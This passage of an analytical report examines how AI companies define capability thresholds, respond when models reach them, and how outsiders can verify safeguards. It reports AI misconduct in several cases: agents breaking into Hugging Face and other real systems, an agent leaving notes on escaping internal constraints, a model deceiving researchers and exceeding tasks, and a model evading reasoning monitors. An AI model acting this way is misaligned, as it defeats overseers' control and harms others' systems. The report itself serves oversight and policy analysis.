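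### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3.0 added two kinds of public document. The first is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

Two of the goals Anthropic had completed by April 2026 were to launch a set of security research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It is easy to verify that these were completed, but completing them doesn't show that anything has become safer. A harder goal, because it included a comparison the company could have failed, was to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system,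 compared its findings with those from bug bounties held between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

Later that month, Anthropic set a goal for policy on the pace of AI development as well as on dangerous models, with a 15 January 2027 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

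The second document is a risk report, due every three to six months. Anthropic must describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place. It must also state whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misaligned models alone.

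Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it, so a lapse is not a breach if the company discloses it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too. Outside review is required only in some circumstances.

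### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the automated research threshold, and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the higher weapons threshold |
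| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefined the automated research threshold, required Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted a report, and limited guaranteed access to the full version to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The automated research threshold has been the hardest to define. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

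Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, for a combined factor of 9. Two years at that rate give a factor of 81, so crossing the threshold would require roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year.

The July revision clarified that AI does not cross the threshold if it only makes up for a decline in other sources of progress. For example, if the pace of progress would have fallen by half without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to its old level, research is going twice as fast as it would without them, but the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace doesn't show that. The distinction makes sense, but it requires the company to estimate how fast it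 would have progressed without its own tools.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that models might plausibly have crossed it by mid-July.

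### Was the change justified?

Anthropic gives three reasons for giving up the old commitment. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. For the third reason, Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

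Its broader argument is that if a careful developer pauses while careless competitors don't, the competitors set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. That could increase the total risk. This is possible, and a promise that a company knows it can't keep isn't worth much. Changing the policy openly in February was also more honest than finding an excuse after a model had crossed a threshold would have been.

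However, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because of a forecast of what competitors would do, less than nine months before it declared the automated research threshold met. The argument is also in tension with Anthropic's claim that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If companies follow one another's policies, weakening one could lead others to weaken theirs. GovAI sees value in the roadmaps and risk reports, but also worries that other developers may weaken their commitments.

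*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, November 2026) reported mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. In 2025, a reader could name a condition under which Anthropic would have to stop. The 2026 policy makes this much harder, because the reader would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic was and how safe every competitor's unreleased models were.

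Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a general halt to AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that developers need to slow down. Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. A law would address the competition problem better than a company's promise, since it would bind careless developers as well. Until Congress passes one, though, each company is free to continue under the argument for coordination.

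### Limits measured by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree to common limits on AI development, using perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control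 over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to guess the next fragment of a word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments, and lower is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss:

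loss = log(perplexity)

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. The models' abilities changed greatly over this seemingly small drop.

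Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals, even though they scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. Companies could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the remaining effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous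 path".

This would be a form of trigger avoidance, like a bank selling loans in December to stay below $10 billion. The company would have kept to the limit exactly as written, so it would be hard to call this cheating. The Nunn-McCurdy formula has a similar gap for development costs.

One advantage of perplexity over the measures used in other fields is that it is available earlier. A bank's capital falls after its loans have gone bad, and a weapon's unit cost often exceeds its threshold after production has begun. Developers can measure perplexity before a model has finished training, and can often predict it before training starts, so a company that wanted to stop at a limit would have time to do so.

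Comparing companies is harder because each one measures loss on its own private code, and a model that scores 0.7 on one company's code may be very different from a model that scores 0.7 on another's. A public test would allow comparison, but companies could then train on it, deliberately or by accident. An outside body could keep a secret test and run it on every company's models. Neither of OpenAI's two essays names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators working inside the companies.

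Other measures track the danger more directly but are harder to measure precisely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Turning the share of research done by AI into a single figure would take a lot of judgement, and the company would supply the records. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

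Pachocki suggests using loss together with other measurements, which would make the limit harder to game. But that covers only the first half of an if-then commitment. Companies would also have to agree on how well they must be able to monitor a model before crossing the limit, and nobody has a number for that. If each company judges for itself whether its monitoring is good enough, the one that most wants to continue may be the first to decide that it is.

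## What did AI companies do when their models reached a threshold?

Until May 2025, the frameworks required little more than testing, because no company had found a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The table lists six cases in which Anthropic or OpenAI published its conclusion about a model.

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
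| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Help with weapons, lower level | Could not rule out a crossing | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Released it with safeguards for High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in cybersecurity | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Released it with safeguards for High |
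| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Automating entry-level AI research | Not crossed, but hard to rule out | Published a report on the risk of sabotage |
| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cybersecurity | Could not rule out a crossing, then confirmed one | Paused some work, then released it with stronger safeguards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | None published | Fell short of the company's safety standard | Did not release it |

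### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. In one test described in the model's system card, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. The result did not show that the model had crossed the threshold, but it was too high to rule that out.

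Anthropic called the safeguards a precaution because its policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But according to the company's own summary, the policy also required the higher standard for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Uncertainty was therefore enough to trigger the higher standard, and the policy probably required the safeguards that Anthropic presented as a choice.

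Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of content about weapons. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. The company's safeguards plan exempts some users from these classifiers. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must authorize access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data makes it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

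Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers its security standard covered. According to its change log, the old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had to work on. It may therefore have lowered the standard to one it could meet, but it has not published enough about its controls for outsiders to tell whether they would have failed the old version.

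Outsiders can test the classifiers by attacking them, but they have no similar way to test how well the model weights are protected. Anthropic ran a bug bounty that invited outsiders to attack its classifiers.

### OpenAI's first High models

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser to carry out tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a second model judges whether an answer is safe to show.

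OpenAI used more explicit tests before it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. High means that a model removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI used three sets of tests as warning signs, each with its own pass mark. According to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card, OpenAI judged that model to be below High in November 2025 but expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

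GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares it with the previous version:

- It did equally well on hacking puzzles from professional-level competitions.
- It scored 90 percent, up from 87, on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.
- It completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, up from 8. An attack counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

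OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an attack. It therefore said only that it could not rule out High, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026).

Outside testing gives some support to the more cautious description. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, found the model materially similar to its predecessors. The model did not complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

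The safeguards had clear weaknesses. OpenAI used a two-stage monitor like the one for biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 78 percent of dangerous requests and 89 percent of dangerous answers. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on every example. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. It worked on 78 percent of the requests in a set OpenAI provided, with up to 200 attempts per request.

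OpenAI took the testers' results as evidence that defeating the monitor required a lot of effort. The institute's result is probably a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do, and OpenAI observed that more skilled teams succeeded faster. OpenAI's internal safety group still found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, partly because the company expected to detect users who got past the monitor. The group relied on judgement to decide this, although written thresholds had triggered the response.

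### The dispute over missing safeguards

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. California law had required large AI developers to follow their published frameworks since January.

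OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the system card.

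OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Other findings in the system card make its conclusion less certain. OpenAI thought the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be an adequate safeguard against harm from that use.

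The critics' reading fits the text of the framework better than OpenAI's does. OpenAI concedes in its note that the wording could suggest that High cyber ability was enough to require the safeguards. The company published its narrower reading only with the release, much as EcoHealth found exceptions to its growth limit only after it had the results. OpenAI may be right that a model without long-range autonomy poses little danger of this kind, but in that case it should have amended the framework first.

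### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents running a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all internal runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the ones it considered riskiest.

A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that there had been several warning signs. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

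On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

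OpenAI isolated its test environments, strengthened protection of Astra's weights and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It paused activities that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. A separate two-week pause in some training, which also affected Astra, was a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

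It is unclear whether OpenAI did everything the framework required. At Critical, development must halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue, and on 18 August it was still introducing new security requirements. But it had not yet declared the threshold crossed, so it could argue that the duty to halt did not apply.

OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI was reporting both to the software's maintainers, so outsiders can confirm at least one of the results.

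OpenAI also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after declaring it Critical, but limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. One safeguard, monitoring the model's written reasoning, had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to. OpenAI also said Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

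Astra is the only case in the table where a company declared that its model had crossed a published capability threshold. The finding led to real changes and, according to OpenAI, delayed the release. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report.

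OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that it will give up a release for safety reasons. The launch had been planned for October, and people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But no published capability threshold explains the decision. In August, OpenAI had said it would require stronger evidence that models behave as intended, as part of an approach that goes beyond its framework. It did not say what score would count as a pass, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, met the same standard.

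### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic responded to dangerous cyber abilities by selling the same model in two forms. In June 2026 it launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, with added cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for broader use, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It did the same on 9 November with Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use.

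For biology, the arrangement fits Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 safeguards in place. For cybersecurity, the July version of its policy contained no capability threshold, so those restrictions must have come from more general judgement. The public can try to break Fable's safeguards, but has to rely on Anthropic to choose suitable users for Mythos. Anthropic may choose many, since a week before launching Mythos 5 it gave about 150 more organizations access to an earlier version.

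The most abrupt interruption came from outside Anthropic's policy. The US government raised national security concerns, and the company suspended access to both models three days after the June launch. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal and that the models returned on 1 July.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels below its thresholds so it can start work on safeguards before a model crosses one. In spring 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the threshold, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed the early-warning level for weapons.

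This is a sensible use of a lower threshold, but Google published some of the evidence late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental, although people were already using the model.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own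 model card.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This is plausible but unproven, because a model can also score higher by spending longer on each question. Either way, users had the updated mode before outsiders could read any test results for it.

xAI's record is worse. Its February 2025 draft framework was mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came out in August, six months after the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. That version set a 50 percent limit on lying. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

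xAI found an exception to its rule even though the rule set a precise limit. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, complied with a score of 49 percent, but that score doesn't show whether xAI made the model more honest or only aimed to get below the limit.

### Lapses that Anthropic admitted

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several failures besides the tests it had finished three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. This was the most serious lapse for a system that depends on thresholds, because a model tested this way can look less capable than it is.

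The policy also required tests that would give warning before a model became dangerous, with enough margin for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to do this. It said its methods could not make such predictions reliably, and it relied on rough estimates instead.

Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could not have found most of them from the company's published results, so Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But a company that never publishes such a review may look more compliant than one that does.

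### Scores for the White House commitments

The broadest comparison of companies' conduct, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier set of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their abilities. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders.

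A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76 percent. All the researchers then discussed the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
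| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53 percent. They scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92 percent, but half of them made no models that generate sound or images and mostly got the points automatically. They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them.

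Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Anthropic was the only company to document a programme against insider threats, and a few months later it partly excluded such threats from its security standard.

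The study measures how much of the companies' conduct an outsider could confirm in 2024, which was very little for the security of model weights. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The company may have protected its weights well and kept the details from potential thieves, and some of the low scorers barely developed models of their own. A score can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also does not show what companies would have done without the commitments.

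### Acting without declaring a crossing

Activating safeguards as a precaution protects the public while the evidence is unclear. If Anthropic had waited for proof that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, many people could have used the model without the new safeguards. But precautionary activation also lets a company avoid saying whether its model has crossed a threshold, and other duties may depend on the answer.

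Anthropic originally promised to define its next safety level before a model reached ASL-3. In a discussion of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept that promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic said it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. It also reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that the model had not.

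When companies are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, they don't always act as if it has. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had responded to similar doubts about weapons earlier by acting as if the threshold had been crossed.

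Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. The practical difference was smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic published a report on sabotage that included much of the same material anyway. METR had reviewed an earlier report of this kind on Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) noted that its policy did not rely on that earlier report, because Opus 4 had not crossed the research threshold either, so a weak argument would not have stopped the company from using the model.

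Companies also have a motive to find that a model is below a threshold that would trigger burdensome requirements. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure should be strongest where the required response is to stop, and weakest where safeguards add little burden, as with Anthropic's classifiers, which needed only a moderate amount of extra computing.

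### The case that frameworks prompted real work

Companies can point to safeguards that they began preparing before they needed them. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it was already building its ASL-3 safeguards. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then put them in place although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. The safeguards were ready for the next model. OpenAI predicted that its models would reach the High threshold in biology and later in cybersecurity, and both times it had safeguards in place at release. The cyber safeguards took several teams months to build.

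The later measures were also more burdensome, which makes them hard to dismiss as publicity. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

But by then OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, state attorneys general were threatening legal consequences, and California law required it to follow its framework. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI prepared in 2024 and 2025 are better evidence that the frameworks themselves made a difference, because that work came before the break-in and the law taking effect. But neither company is known to have delayed a release in 2025 to finish its safeguards, so the 2025 cases don't show whether a framework alone would make a company delay a release.

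## How can outsiders check that promised precautions were taken?

Most of what the public knows about how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their thresholds comes from the companies themselves. Their staff ran most of the tests, decided what the results meant and wrote the system cards. To confirm a company's account, an outsider has to answer five questions, and the company holds most of the evidence needed to answer them.

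| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company test the model in time? | Dated test logs, and the dates when staff and customers began using the model | The company, except for the public release date |
| Did it classify the result by its written rule? | Full results, the version of the policy in force that day, and a record of who decided what | The company, except for the policy |
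| Were the safeguards in place before the deadline? | Dated records of when engineers switched each one on, and interviews with the engineers | The company |
| Do the safeguards work? | Attacks on the model's filters, and attempts to break into the systems that store its weights | Anyone can attack a public model's filters, but only the company can permit a test of its own systems |
| Are they still in place? | Unannounced checks, and logs of outages and exemptions | The company, except for filters that outsiders can test again |

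Without a company's help, outsiders can attack its public model and compare its statements with its policy. They learn almost nothing this way about whether the company acted on time. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, and the public knows this only because Anthropic disclosed it.

Records made at the time are better evidence than explanations written afterwards. NIH could reject EcoHealth's claim about a locked computer system because the system had logged EcoHealth's visits. An AI company could keep its own logs private but publish a digital fingerprint of each one, a short string of characters computed from the text, on the day staff wrote it. Investigators who later obtained the log could recompute the fingerprint, which would differ if anyone had changed even one date. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the log, but not that it was accurate to begin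 with.

### How many checks are enough?

When a safeguard consists of many similar parts, an outside checker can inspect a random sample of them. Anthropic, for example, says it protects its model weights with more than 100 security controls, and a large developer's AI agents carry out far more internal tasks than anyone could review by hand.

Suppose a tenth of a large number of similar controls have lapsed. Each random check then has a 90 percent chance of landing on a control that works, so

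chance of finding at least one lapse = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of checks. With 29 checks, the chance is 95 percent. Rarer lapses take many more.

| Share of controls that have lapsed | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Twenty-nine clean checks are good evidence that fewer than a tenth of the controls have lapsed, but weak evidence that all of them work. If one in a hundred controls has lapsed, 29 checks will find no lapses about three times out of four. Because some controls matter more than others, a checker should examine every control whose failure could by itself expose the weights, and sample only the rest.

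An outside checker has to choose which records to sample, and has to choose them from a complete list. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August 2026 while compiling material for METR's investigation of the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, which no sample of the 141,000 could have revealed.

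Sampling doesn't help with a threshold that a model crosses only once. If a company released a model a week before its safeguards were ready, outsiders would have one decision to examine, and if they checked the following month, they would find every safeguard running. The only evidence of the lapse would be the records from that week and the memories of the people who were there.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

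METR has published several outside reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk. In a 2025 pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by Anthropic's models, and asked for more evidence. The table shows how METR's access and independence varied in 2026.

| Published | Subject | What Anthropic provided | Redactions and control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic redacted five passages from its own public report |
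| May | Section on automated research in the February risk report | Details of a staff survey and of internal monitoring | Anthropic could veto the review, but redacted nothing |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, a staff interview, and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| October | Section on misaligned models in the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
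| November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Internal training data, results for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In March, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". METR was less satisfied with the reasoning, because it worried that the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, and it remained uncertain whether the model was unable to hide bad goals. METR thought publishing the five redacted passages would have a downside for Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk, although the company could have released part of one.

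METR learned things from the private answers that it could not have learned from the public report. Anthropic told METR that one experiment, which tested how well the model could carry out a secret task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. As a result, METR was slightly less concerned about that ability but expected slightly more undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

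The May review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, dealt directly with classification. In February, Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research. The review explains that Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which was poorly suited to the purpose. On the most important question, the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". An employee who saw a 40 percent chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher would therefore have counted as evidence against its having that ability.

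Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct its report. An outsider with only the published documents would not have known that the answer was missing.

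METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. People had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it could automate research in a dangerous field. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that the decision in February was well founded.

METR (2026) did the September evaluation before release, but on weaker terms: it worked without pay, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and ran few tests of its own. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They changed some wording after Anthropic commented, but none of their conclusions.

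METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the deepest access of the five. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. But readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed confidential information that it thought could help other developers move faster.

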